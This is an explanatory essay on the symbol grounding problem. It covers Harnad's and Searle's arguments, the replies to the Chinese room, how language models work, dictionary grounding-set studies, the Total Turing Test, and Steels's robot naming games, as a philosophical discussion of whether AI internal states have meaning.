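# The symbol grounding problem and whether AI systems understand what their internal states are about

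## What representation, reference and grounding mean

The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how a system's internal states can mean things in the world for the system itself, and not only for the people who interpret it. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in 1990. He had in mind computer programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he argued that symbols linked only to other symbols have no meaning of their own. The problem arose again with language models, neural networks that learn from text and can write fluently about rainstorms or uranium without direct contact with either. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether these models' internal states are about rainstorms and uranium. The answer affects how people may describe AI systems, since a system can hardly have beliefs or goals about uranium if nothing inside it is about uranium.

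Temperature is a convenient test case. In an old mechanical thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch that starts the boiler. A line on a printed weather map connects the places where forecasters expect ten degrees. A language model asked what to pack for Oslo in January computes long lists of numbers to produce an answer, and even much simpler lists can correlate with temperature. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) cites earlier work on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that record only which words tend to occur near which others. Researchers placed these vectors along a line between opposites and recovered people's ratings of how hot or cold things are.

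Does the thermostat, the map or the language model mean anything by its state? *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, by the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), says that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it does about a person, and useful when it helps people predict or repair the machine. The map seems clearly not to mean anything by its state, because its line means something only to readers. Whether the language model does is disputed, and the debate uses specialized terms.

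### Representation, vehicle, content and referent

Here, a representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, gives the example of a person seeing a cab approach. The state is in the person's head and the cab is in the street, yet the state lets the person step aside or hail the cab. Words, maps and photographs also represent things, but they are public objects, and the grounding problem concerns states inside a system.

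The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing, such as the bend in the metal strip or a pattern of activity in a brain or network. Martínez notes that the word is useful because it lets researchers talk about the item before deciding what it represents, or whether it represents anything.

A representation's content is what it is about. This can be a whole state of affairs, such as that a cab is approaching, or only an ingredient of one, as when the concept *dog* has dogs as its content. Philosophers also distinguish indicative content, which informs, from imperative content, which directs action. A single state can have both. If the thermostat's bent strip has any content, that content is both "the room is cold" and "heat the room".

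The referent is the thing in the world that a word or representation picks out. Content and referent can come apart, and Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give cases where they do. "Cicero" and "Tully" are names for one and the same Roman, and still someone can believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did. People have believed in Poseidon, and their beliefs had a content although there was no Poseidon for them to pick out. (The philosophers' word for aboutness in general is "intentionality", which has no special connection with doing things on purpose.)

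A state misrepresents when its content does not match how the world is. Misrepresentation gets much attention in this literature because, without the possibility of error, little would distinguish representation from correlation, which is common. For example, heart rate rises with excitement, and the number of rings in a tree stump rises with the age of the tree, though nothing in the tree uses the rings to tell its age.

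*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term "representation", illustrates the difference between representing something and carrying information about it with the example of prismatic glasses that flip the image. Someone who puts them on will at first reach left for an object on the right. The natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where the object is. But their internal states depend on the scene just as regularly as anyone else's, so they carry just as much information about it, and a measure of correlation would not detect the error.

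Martínez makes a similar point using a deliberately crude theory that nobody holds, on which a state represents whatever causes it. If a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp both cause the same state in a viewer, then on this theory the state means "red, or white under a red lamp". That is true of both walls, so the viewer can never be mistaken. A workable theory needs a standard by which the state is wrong about the white wall, and much of the disagreement between theories of content is about where that standard comes from.

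Different fields use the word "representation" differently, which causes trouble when they argue with each other. Computer scientists often call any internal state that varies with a network's input a "representation" of that input, whether or not the network uses it and whether or not it could be wrong. Baker and colleagues consider this definition perfectly good for some kinds of research. It is too weak for the grounding problem, because by this definition almost every number in a language model represents something.

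### Derived and intrinsic meaning

A printed book about Paris has content, but nobody thinks the book understands it. Dennett and Haugeland ask what makes the ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" a sentence about Napoleon. The usual answer is that the marks belong to a language whose speakers have beliefs about Napoleon and want to communicate about him. The book's meaning is likewise derived, which means that it exists only because people assign it.

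Harnad calls a state's meaning intrinsic if the state has it independently of any outside interpreter. Human thoughts are the standard example. A woman's belief that London is crowded is about London even if nobody else ever learns that she holds it. Intrinsic meaning in this sense can depend on the state's history and surroundings as well as on what is inside the head, as long as no interpreter has to supply it.

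Putting a book into a computer does not obviously give it meaning of its own. Dennett and Haugeland imagine a computerized encyclopedia that answers typed questions, which a naive user might mistake for a person. It is still a tool, and on the intuitive view its states have only the meaning that its makers and users give them.

Their other example, a drinks machine that accepts US quarters, shows that errors can be derived as well. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state. A good counterfeit does too, and the owners count that as a mistake. Suppose the owners then ship the machine to Panama. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard machines cannot tell the two coins apart. The machine itself is unchanged and still enters the same physical state for the same objects, but accepting a US quarter is now a mistake,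 because the owners want the machine to detect quarter-balboas instead.

Dennett and Haugeland call the intuition that these examples bring out a persuasive theme but "not really an argument". They think the most promising approach denies that mental states have an original kind of meaning that sentences and maps lack. If that approach is right, it would be a mistake to measure machines against some special property of brains, and the question would be what any system, brain or machine, needs for its states to have content.

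### Content, understanding and consciousness

Much of the argument about AI treats three separate questions as one: whether a state has content, whether the system understands that content, and whether the system is conscious. When a simple cell in the visual cortex responds to an edge, many neuroscientists would say that its activity represents the edge. But the cell understands nothing about edges, and the person may not know that the cell exists. Consciousness concerns whether there is any experience, and a definition of content or understanding does not settle that by itself.

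In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) claim that the internal states of language models can be about the world, but decline to claim that the models understand anything. They think having such content may be an important step toward understanding but is probably not enough for it. They also use this distinction to separate two classic arguments. They take the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, to be about understanding, and Harnad's problem to be about whether a system's symbols mean anything, whatever understanding turns out to be.

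Some philosophers reject the separation between having meaningful states and having a mind. Franz Brentano, who revived the term "intentionality" in the nineteenth century, held that all mental phenomena have aboutness and that nothing else does. Anyone who accepts this will think that a machine whose states have meaning of their own has a mind, or, more likely, that no machine has such states. McCarthy instead proposed ascribing mental qualities to machines one at a time, rather than as a single concept of mind. His approach is the safer starting point because it allows that a machine's states could have content without the machine being conscious. The claim that content and consciousness go together would need its own argument.

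### Five senses of "grounding"

"Grounding" has several technical meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

- Referential grounding is the connection between a representation and its referent, such as the connection between the word "Paris" and the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding is a connection between a representation and a system's own perception and action. A person's concept of football has it if the concept is tied to the movements of kicking and the sight of a pitch.
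- Relational grounding is a connection between one representation and others, as when a learner grasps "bachelor" by way of "unmarried" and "male".
- Communicative grounding is what speakers do to establish that they have understood each other, for instance when one asks the other to repeat a garbled remark.
- Epistemic grounding is a link between language and a store of information. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s for diagnosing infectious blood diseases, had it because it searched a base of medical rules and facts.

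Harnad's problem concerns referential grounding, and from here on "grounding" without an adjective means referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière identify it as the relevant kind by ruling out the others. Tying a word to a mental image, for example, connects two representations inside the same system but doesn't explain how the image is connected to anything outside. A chatbot that looks up its answers in a database has epistemic grounding, but the database consists of more symbols. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding connects representations to things in the world, but holds that the problem remains unsolved for language models. The journal version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), argues instead that these models can have referential grounding even without images or a body.

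### How a language model works

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vectors, using a mechanism called attention to draw on the vectors of earlier tokens, so that "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings". The numbers in these vectors are among the model's activations. Llama-2-7B, one of the models that Barenholtz examined and a small one by current standards, has 4,096 of them per token at each of its 32 layers. From the final vector, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that govern the calculation, to make the token that actually came next more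 probable, which means lowering the average value of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens). As a result, tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. These vectors therefore reflect how people use the words, whereas the symbols in older AI programs were arbitrary.

After training most widely used models to predict text, developers train them further on feedback, for instance by having people judge the model's answers and adjusting its parameters to make the preferred kind more likely. They also train them on tasks with a checkable result, such as writing code that has to pass a test. Many current models take images as well as text, encoding both as vectors, and many use tools to search for documents, run programs or operate a computer. Some control robots, and developers train these on language, camera images and records of the robot's own movements. An argument about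 a system that has only predicted text may therefore fail for a system with this further training. In a 2026 blog post that shares their paper's title, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that it is no longer obvious which part of such a system would carry the content. It could be the underlying model, a planning component, or the whole arrangement of model, memory and tools as it runs.

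## The argument that symbols alone carry no meaning

Harnad (1990) directed his argument in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* at a theory of the human mind. Many cognitive scientists believed that thinking is manipulating symbols by rules, so that someone's belief that it is cold is a string of symbols in a mental code. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn were leading defenders of this theory. They thought the symbols and rules were what mattered, and that neurons, transistors or anything else could implement them. Harnad objected that the theory does not explain how the symbols come to mean anything to the system that uses them.

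### What a symbol system is

Harnad drew a definition with eight parts from earlier work on computation:

1. A symbol system has a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer.
2. It manipulates them by explicit rules.
3. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens.
4. The manipulation depends only on the shape of the tokens and never on their meaning.
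5. It consists of combining and recombining tokens.
6. Some tokens are primitive.
7. Others are strings composed of primitive tokens.
8. People can systematically assign a meaning to the whole system, including its tokens, strings and rules.

A program that adds numbers in decimal notation is a simple case. To add 7 and 5, it looks up the two numerals in a table, writes "2" and carries "1". A numeral's "shape" is any physical feature that the machine uses to tell tokens apart, such as a voltage. The shapes are arbitrary, because if a programmer replaced every "7" with a star, in both the table and the sums, the program would work as before. People can read all of its strings as being about numbers.

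A thermostat is not a symbol system under Harnad's definition. It behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but that rule is not written anywhere inside it. Harnad requires a symbol system to meet all eight of his conditions because people can describe almost anything as following rules. He also thinks that an isolated item cannot be a symbol, since the assigned meanings have to make sense across the entire system.

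### The Chinese room

Searle had attacked the same theory ten years earlier in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story does not mention this. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that the program literally understood the stories, a position Searle called "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

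Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He reads English but no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with English instructions for matching the characters by shape and handing certain characters back. Unknown to him, they call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call the characters he returns "answers" and the instructions "the program". Eventually the instructions become so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, which he understands. His Chinese answers look as good from outside as his English ones, but he understands none of the Chinese. Since he does everything that Schank's computer does, Searle concludes that the computer understands nothing either. Its symbols have, in his phrase, "only a syntax but no semantics": there are rules for arranging them,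 but they have no meaning.

The thought experiment relies on an assumption that Searle's opponents make. Harnad (2001) explains in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* that if mental states are just states of a program, it makes no difference what runs the program. Anything that runs the right program for Chinese must understand Chinese, including a man with a rulebook. So if the man understands no Chinese, the theory is false. Some critics answer that a computer is the right kind of thing to run the program and a man is not. In Harnad's view, they have then given up the theory they wanted to defend.

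### Replies to the Chinese room

The most persistent objection, the systems reply, holds that the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize all of it and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. He would know that the English word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but he would know only which Chinese symbols follow which. Searle also thinks the reply begs the question, because the only reason to believe that the system understands is that it gives good answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

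Searle's memorization argument is weaker than it looks, because parts of a person can do things that the person cannot. He argues that once the man has memorized the system, it is part of him, so it cannot understand Chinese if he does not. But a woman's immune system can tell apart viruses that she cannot. Daniel Dennett made a related objection in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that nobody had claimed the extra paper gives the man new powers, only that the whole system has powers he lacks. Harnad sides with Searle. He regards the idea that memorizing meaningless symbols would create a second mind inside the man as ad hoc speculation, though he concedes that the Chinese room is not a proof. The case depends on whose intuition is more plausible, and intuitions about a man who has memorized an entire language-processing program are probably weak evidence.

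The systems reply also leaves the grounding problem unsolved, because it does not explain what connects the system's symbol for hamburgers to actual hamburgers. Counting the man's paper as part of the system adds symbols, but it does not give the system any more contact with food than the man has alone.

In the robot reply, engineers give the computer contact with the world by putting it inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it moves about, hammers nails and eats. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that thinking is more than symbol manipulation. He also denies that the robot would understand anything. He imagines himself inside it, receiving symbols from the camera and handing out others that drive the motors, without knowing where any of them come from or go. He only follows rules about the symbols' shapes, and doesn't see what is in front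 of the robot or intend to move its arm.

However, Searle's answer to the systems reply does not work for this version. He had the man memorize the rules and so become the whole system, but the man cannot memorize a robot's camera. Harnad makes the same point about any system that is only partly computational, arguing that the man does only some of what the system does, so his failure to understand is no evidence about the whole. The thought experiment therefore does not show that the robot lacks understanding, though this is no positive reason to believe that it has any.

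Another reply proposes a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle imagines a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, he says, because the simulation copies only the pattern of firings, not the brain's power to cause mental states. He doesn't say which features of the brain give it that power, so someone who thinks the pattern is what matters has little reason to change their mind. He admits that if a robot with such a simulated brain behaved just like a person, people would be unable to resist crediting it with a mind. He thinks they would stop once they learned that a formal program accounted for its behavior.

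### The Chinese/Chinese dictionary

Harnad's own example replaces the man in the room with someone who has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. She looks up the word for zebra and finds the characters for "striped horse". She looks those up and finds more characters. Harnad calls this a merry-go-round, because she passes from one meaningless string to the next and never learns what any of them means.

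He thinks this task is difficult but perhaps not impossible, since cryptologists have done something similar with ancient languages and secret codes. But they already had a first language and knew about the world. They could count how often words occurred and guess what an ancient people or an enemy government was likely to write about.

In the harder version, the learner has to acquire Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary, with no other language to translate into and no experience of horses or stripes. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and closer to the task facing a purely symbolic model of the mind. In a note he adds that all of Chinese literature, every computer program and anything else people can write in symbols would help no more than the dictionary. A language model trained only on text is in roughly the same position as this learner.

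The two versions differ only in what the learner brings to the dictionary. The cryptologist already has thoughts about horses and stripes, and deciphers the dictionary by matching its symbols to those thoughts. The example therefore supports the claim that people who already have some meaning can get more from a dictionary. It is weaker evidence that no process could get meaning from symbols alone, because it relies on what a human learner could manage.

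### The argument in steps

Harnad does not number his premises, but the argument can be put as follows:

1. A symbol system manipulates its tokens by their shape alone.
2. The shape of the tokens does not fix what they mean.
3. So any meaning they have comes from outside the system, from the people who interpret it.
4. The meanings of our thoughts do not come from outside interpreters.
5. So thinking is not symbol manipulation alone.

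Premise 1 is true by definition, but it covers only how the system gets from one token to the next and doesn't specify what produced the token. If a sensor in a weather station makes a computer store the numeral 10, the temperature caused that token, even though the program then processes it only by its form. Neurons also respond to the electrical and chemical properties of signals and not to what the signals are about, so if processing by physical form ruled out meaning, it would rule it out for brains too.

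An electronic circuit illustrates premise 2. Suppose its output is at high voltage only when both inputs are. If high voltage means "true", the circuit computes "and". If low voltage means "true", the same circuit computes "or", because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. Nothing in the circuit determines which reading is correct. Harnad notes that mathematicians of different schools agree that manipulating symbols alone does not capture the symbols' intended interpretation.

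One circuit is an easy case, though, because an interpretation of a whole language has to make sense of millions of strings at once, and far fewer interpretations can do that. Cryptologists succeed partly because patterns among symbols contain information about their subject matter. So premise 2 is safe for single tokens and small systems but more doubtful for large ones. Whether the relations among symbols could ever narrow the options to one is a separate dispute. Even if a cryptologist found the only reading that fits, they would have learned what the symbols could be about, but it wouldn't follow that the symbols were about those things for the system that produced them.

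The step to 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Even if shape doesn't fix a token's meaning, it doesn't follow that interpreters do. The meaning might depend on what normally causes the token, what job it does in the machine, or what it was selected to do over the machine's history. These all go beyond the token's shape, but they don't require anyone to interpret the machine. The step is sound for a purely formal symbol system, which has only shapes and rules, but a real machine also has a history and surroundings.

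Most people accept premise 4. Harnad writes that when we take our own sentences and chess moves to mean something, "we know at first hand that that's literally true". There is also a regress argument for the premise. If all meaning came from interpreters, an interpreter's thoughts would need another interpreter, and so on forever. Dennett and Haugeland doubt that mental states have an original kind of meaning that other things lack. If they are right, the contrast between human thoughts and machine symbols is less sharp than Harnad assumes, but someone still has to explain what makes a thought or a symbol about horses.

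I think the argument shows that symbols alone carry no meaning. Rules for manipulating symbols by their shape do not determine what the symbols are about, so a theory of thought needs something more. The argument does not show that thinking involves no symbol manipulation, and Harnad criticizes Searle for sometimes drawing that stronger conclusion.

### Connecting symbols to the world "in the right way"

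Fodor accepted that running a program is not enough for meaning. He thought symbols get their meaning from the symbol system's causal connections to the world, provided it is connected "in the right way". On this view, the mind can still be a symbol system, connected to sense organs such as eyes and ears.

Harnad answers that finding the right way to connect symbols to the world is nearly the whole problem of cognition. If each definition in the Chinese/Chinese dictionary were connected to the world in the right way, he remarks, we would hardly need the words it defines. He accuses Fodor and others of treating thought as a self-contained module that needs only peripheral devices to "see" the objects its symbols refer to. But distinguishing horses from everything that resembles them is hard, and a theory that leaves this task to the peripheral devices fails to explain what it needed to explain.

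Searle replied to Fodor that engineers could link a symbol to egg foo yung by any causal route they liked, and the man in the room still wouldn't know that it meant egg foo yung. If the man does learn the meaning from the causal link, he understands the symbol because the link has produced something in him beyond the symbol and its cause.

This response seems to me to confuse two of the questions that the previous section separated. It shows that a causal link does not make the man understand the symbol, but the symbol could still have content, just as a cell in the visual cortex can represent an edge without anyone knowing about the cell. Harnad's objection is better because he grants that a connection could supply meaning and asks which connection would. An omelet in bad light might also cause the symbol, just as the white wall under a red lamp caused the wrong state in Martínez's example,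 and "in the right way" does not explain why the symbol is about the dish alone.

### Different targets and different hopes

Harnad and Searle agree that symbol manipulation is not enough for a mind, but Searle's argument is about understanding and Harnad's is about whether symbols mean anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's wider target as functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever material plays those roles. Someone could answer Harnad's narrower question without settling whether the system is conscious, and Harnad admits that even a fully grounded model might fail to capture subjective meaning.

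Searle and Harnad also disagree about what to do next. Searle thinks that anything with a mind must have causal powers equal to those of the brain. He does not insist on neurons, and compares the question to whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he allows that someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. But he gives engineers little guidance, because he does not identify the powers they would have to reproduce. Harnad thinks that the Chinese room discredits only pure computationalism, and that researchers can explore partly or wholly non-computational systems without copying the brain. He proposes using neural networks to tie basic symbols to perception.

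Harnad writes in a note that symbol grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general. If pure symbol systems could produce all the intelligent behavior that engineers want, there would be no reason to demand that their symbols have intrinsic meaning. An automated dictionary, for example, can be useful without understanding its entries.

Harnad suspected that a lack of grounding would harm performance. AI programs of the time could describe a scene sensibly and then fail to account for the fact that a phone stays put when someone hangs up and leaves the room. Harnad attributed such errors to ungrounded symbols, and he compared adding more facts to taking a few more turns through a dictionary, which leads only from symbols to other symbols. Current language models usually get questions like this right. Either good performance needs less grounding than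 he suspected or these models have some grounding, but their performance alone does not show which.

### Whether the argument applies to neural networks

Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems. He agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that the patterns in a network do not split into parts and recombine by formal rules that people could systematically interpret. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered this a serious defect, since language and logic seem to work by combining parts. Harnad also saw an advantage in it, because a network that is not meant to be a symbol system is not subject to the symbol grounding problem.

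The problem also arises for language models. The networks in Harnad's proposal learn to name things from sensory input, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina, with feedback about the correct name. That input connects their names to objects. A network trained only on text receives tokens as arbitrary as the characters in the dictionary, and storing them as vectors does not by itself connect them to horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

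Language models also run on digital computers, which are symbol systems. In one note, Harnad suggests that if a symbolic simulation of a network can do everything the network can, then the network is just a special kind of symbolic model. But in another, he warns against confusing a system with whatever implements it. A computer can simulate the properties of silicon and can be made of silicon, but the properties of silicon are not those of computation. The second note is more helpful here. The program that runs a language model manipulates numerals by explicit rules, and people can systematically interpret those numerals as numbers, but none of these rules refers to zebras. If the model has states about zebras, they are patterns across thousands of activations, and the definition of a symbol system does not settle whether such patterns have content.

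Searle's thought experiment applies more directly to language models. A man with enough time and paper could do all the multiplications and additions that a language model uses to turn a Chinese question into a Chinese answer, and he would learn no Chinese. It would take him far longer than a lifetime, but Harnad dismisses objections about speed because the theory Searle is attacking applies to slow computers too. The systems reply also applies here, and Searle's answer to it has the same weakness.

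Some steps of Harnad's argument are weaker for a trained network than for a dictionary. The network's arithmetic does not depend on what its numbers are about, just as rules for manipulating symbols do not depend on what the symbols mean. But the network's vectors, unlike written characters, are not arbitrary, and the network has a training history. No interpreter assigned a meaning to each pattern that training produced, so the claim that any meaning must come from an interpreter is especially doubtful for trained networks.

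## Grounding words in perception and action

Harnad thought a mind would not have to define every symbol with other symbols if some of its symbols named things it can recognize with its senses. The remaining symbols could then take their meaning from these. He started from what people can do, such as telling two horses apart, judging how alike they are, and identifying a horse as a horse and not a mule. People can also describe horses and understand other people's descriptions. He explained these abilities with iconic, categorical and symbolic representations.

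### Icons and feature detectors

An iconic representation is an internal copy of the pattern that an object produces on the senses. When someone sees a horse, for example, it is a copy of the horse's shape on the retina. To compare two horses, the brain in effect lays one copy over the other and registers the mismatch. Someone who doesn't know what a horse is could make the same comparison.

Stored copies of a horse's shape are not enough to name it, because the shape changes constantly as the horse moves and the shapes of horses blend gradually into those of mules and donkeys. Harnad therefore adds categorical representations, which come from feature detectors that discard most of the copy and keep only the features that reliably separate horses from the things a learner might confuse with them. He thinks some detectors are innate but that people learn most of them, and he suggests that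 the learning mechanism is a neural network that improves through feedback about the correct name.

Which features identify a category depends on what else the learner has to tell it apart from. People might recognize gold by its shiny yellow look until they discover fool's gold and need other features. Harnad holds that even if everything people first called "gold" had been fool's gold, "gold" would still have been the right word for what they were trying to pick out. This example shows a limit of his proposal, because a detector trained only on fool's gold picks out fool's gold. If the word was still about gold, something besides the detector made it so. Harnad sets aside the question of what that was because he is interested in how people learn categories.

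He also denies that copies or detectors mean anything by themselves. A copy of a horse's shape doesn't mean "horse" any more than a camera image does. People can interpret both, but that meaning is derived from their interpretation. A detector that produces "horse" when shown a horse is causally connected to horses, but it only sorts its inputs. Its output is not yet a statement that this is a horse, because the system cannot combine "horse" with anything else.

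### How "zebra" inherits its grounding

Symbolic representations combine words that are already grounded. Suppose a child has learned to recognize horses and stripes, and someone tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes. She then represents a zebra as the string "horse & stripes" and can identify the first one she sees. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from the two words that define it. Harnad thinks the rest of a language could be grounded this way, with the help of a few logical words such as "not" and "all". He holds that some words must be grounded directly, but "horse" need not be one of them.

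The string is cruder than a real definition, since it also fits a horse standing behind a striped fence. Still, the example shows that the learner with the Chinese/Chinese dictionary lacked detectors for horses and stripes, even though she had the same definition, "striped horse". The detectors also limit how people can interpret the symbols. An interpreter who read the child's "horse" as "seven" could not explain why she uses it when a horse walks past.

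Harnad's remark about cameras raises a difficulty. If neither a copy nor a bare label means anything, it is not obvious why a string of labels should. Harnad answers that two tests together fix the meaning. The system must satisfy his eight conditions for a symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. The interpretation then depends on the system's own abilities rather than on what an observer has in mind. This reply is reasonable, but its standard for meaning is demanding. It implies that an animal that recognizes predators but cannot form anything like a sentence has no states that mean predators. Anyone who thinks a cell in the visual cortex can represent an edge will reject that part of the account and say that the detectors already have some content.

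### How few words need direct grounding

In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues calculated how many words a learner would need to know to learn the rest from definitions. They treated each of four English dictionaries as a network, with an arrow from every word in a definition to the word it defines. They left out words like "if" and "is", used only the first meaning of each remaining word, and ignored word order.

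A word is definable from a starting set if every word in its definition is either in the set or itself definable from the set. If a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", a learner must already know one of the words to learn the other. A starting set is enough to define the rest of the dictionary exactly when it contains at least one word from every such circle of definitions. A learner who knows no word in a circle can't learn any of them, because each definition uses another word in the circle. If the learner knows at least one word from every circle, the unknown words form no circles, so at least one of them has a definition made up entirely of known words. The learner adds that word and repeats the process until no unknown words remain.

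The team first removed the words that no definition uses, then the words that had helped to define only those, and so on. They call what remains the kernel. Its words can define every word outside it, but a smaller set is enough to start from, because many kernel words can define each other. The smallest such set is a minimal grounding set. Computer scientists know of no fast method for finding one that works for networks in general. The team found minimal sets for the two smaller dictionaries and, after several days of computation, nearly minimal ones for the two larger.

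| Dictionary | Words analyzed | Kernel | Minimal grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 (nearly minimal) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 (nearly minimal) |

Each minimal set contains between 1.3 and 1.5 percent of the words in its dictionary. A dictionary has only one kernel but a vast number of minimal sets, so two people could start with different words and still learn the rest of the vocabulary from definitions.

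The counts leave out some of what a learner needs. The team's example is the German word "Schadenfreude", defined as "glee at another's misfortune". "Another's glee at misfortune" has the same content words but a different meaning, so the learner also has to know grammar and the small words that the study excluded. A minimal set also includes words for things that a parent could not point at. In all four dictionaries, more than half of the set comes from the core of the kernel, a large cluster of words that lead to one another through their definitions. Core words are on average about as concrete as words outside the kernel. People learn core words younger and use them more often, which fits the idea that they come first, but Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues describe these effects as not very big.

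They also think it almost certainly false that anyone learns one minimal set of words from experience and all the rest from definitions. People learn in both ways throughout their lives. But they insist that some words must get their meaning through the senses before definitions can be of any use. The network shows that definitions cannot be the source of every word's meaning, but it contains no information about what the other source is. Harnad's theory is that the source must be perception and action, and the dictionaries would look the same if that theory were false.

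### The Total Turing Test

A machine passes the ordinary Turing test if people cannot distinguish its typed conversation from a person's. Harnad objects that the test's inputs and outputs are only symbols, so a pass would leave the grounding problem open. His Total Turing Test also requires the machine to recognize and handle the things its words refer to as well as a person can. In the blog post *Vector Grounding?*, which is partly a conversation with GPT-4, he calls the typed version T2 and the robotic version T3. A further level, T4, requires the machine's internal workings to be indistinguishable from a brain's. The machine would have to keep up its performance for a lifetime, not just for a short contest.

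A machine that passed T3 could hardly have symbols connected only to other symbols, since it would have to find an actual apple when asked for one. Failing T3 would be less informative. In the same post, Harnad writes that "apples" is directly grounded for him if he can recognize and manipulate apples. A robot could do this with apples and a few hundred other things and still fail T3 by a wide margin. Passing is therefore good evidence that a system as a whole has grounding, but the test is a poor guide to whether any particular word is grounded.

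### Meaning supplied by designers

A robot might reliably fetch apples even though its engineers supplied the meaning of its word for them. Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, proposed a requirement that rules out such cases, the "zero semantical commitment condition". A solution may not assume that the system has meaningful states built in or let anyone supply meanings from outside. It may give the system sensors, motors and learning algorithms, as long as none of these already contains meanings. They examined eight proposals from fifteen years of research and concluded that none satisfied the condition.

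They think Harnad's proposal fails because of how its network learns. They imagine a robot with a camera that has to learn the category "quadruped animal". If it learns from labeled examples, people choose the examples and correct the answers. If it looks for patterns without labels, people still build in biases and check whether the patterns make sense. Learning from rewards does not help, because a programmer decides what earns a reward. Neither does simulated evolution, because a programmer writes the formula that determines which robots survive.

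The condition rightly excludes a robot whose engineers wrote a table matching words to objects. Read strictly, though, it also seems to exclude children, who are born with perceptual biases and learn words from adults who correct them. In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) argues that nothing can meet the condition, not even the solution Taddeo and Floridi later proposed.

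The condition also conflates how a state got its meaning with whether that meaning still depends on an interpreter. When the owners of the drinks machine shipped it to Panama, the meaning of its state changed because their wishes changed. A girl may have learned "horse" from her parents, but her thoughts about horses would not become thoughts about cows if her parents privately decided that they should. A state can therefore have intrinsic meaning, as the report has defined it, even if a teacher or designer helped give it that meaning, as long as the meaning would survive without them.

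### Steels's robots

The AI researcher Luc Steels set himself a standard close to Taddeo and Floridi's and claimed to have met it. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) describes Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s that could obey an order to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. Shakey connected its words to the world, but its designers had worked out and programmed the meanings of "big" and "pyramid". Later robots learned words from examples, but people chose the examples and took the words from an existing human language. Steels concludes that in both cases the meanings came from humans.

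Steels and his colleagues wanted robots to create their own categories and words. They used several kinds of machine, from movable cameras to humanoid robots 60 centimeters tall, and did not intervene once an experiment had started. In the color guessing game, two robots walk up to a table of color samples. One picks a sample and looks for a color category that separates it from the others. The robots can introduce new distinctions when the task requires them. The first robot then names the category, and the second finds its own category for that name and points to the sample that fits. The game succeeds if both robots chose the same sample. Steels's evidence for his claim is that the robots became more successful at such games.

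Taddeo and Floridi had already examined an earlier guessing game that Steels developed with Paul Vogt, who offered it as part of a solution to the symbol grounding problem. Taddeo and Floridi object that the robots need meaningful categories before they can agree on names for them, so the game only spreads meanings that already exist. They compare it to giving the Chinese/Chinese dictionary to several learners instead of one. The comparison is unfair, because the robots form their categories from what their cameras record, while the dictionary learner has only characters.

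A better objection is that Steels's team wrote the game's rules, gave the robots a shared goal and defined success. Steels holds that something is meaningful if it is important in some way, such as for survival or keeping a job. Colors are important to his robots only because the rules make them so. His claim therefore fails a strict reading of Taddeo and Floridi's condition. It does better, at least for colors, on the weaker requirement that nobody gives the robots their categories or words.

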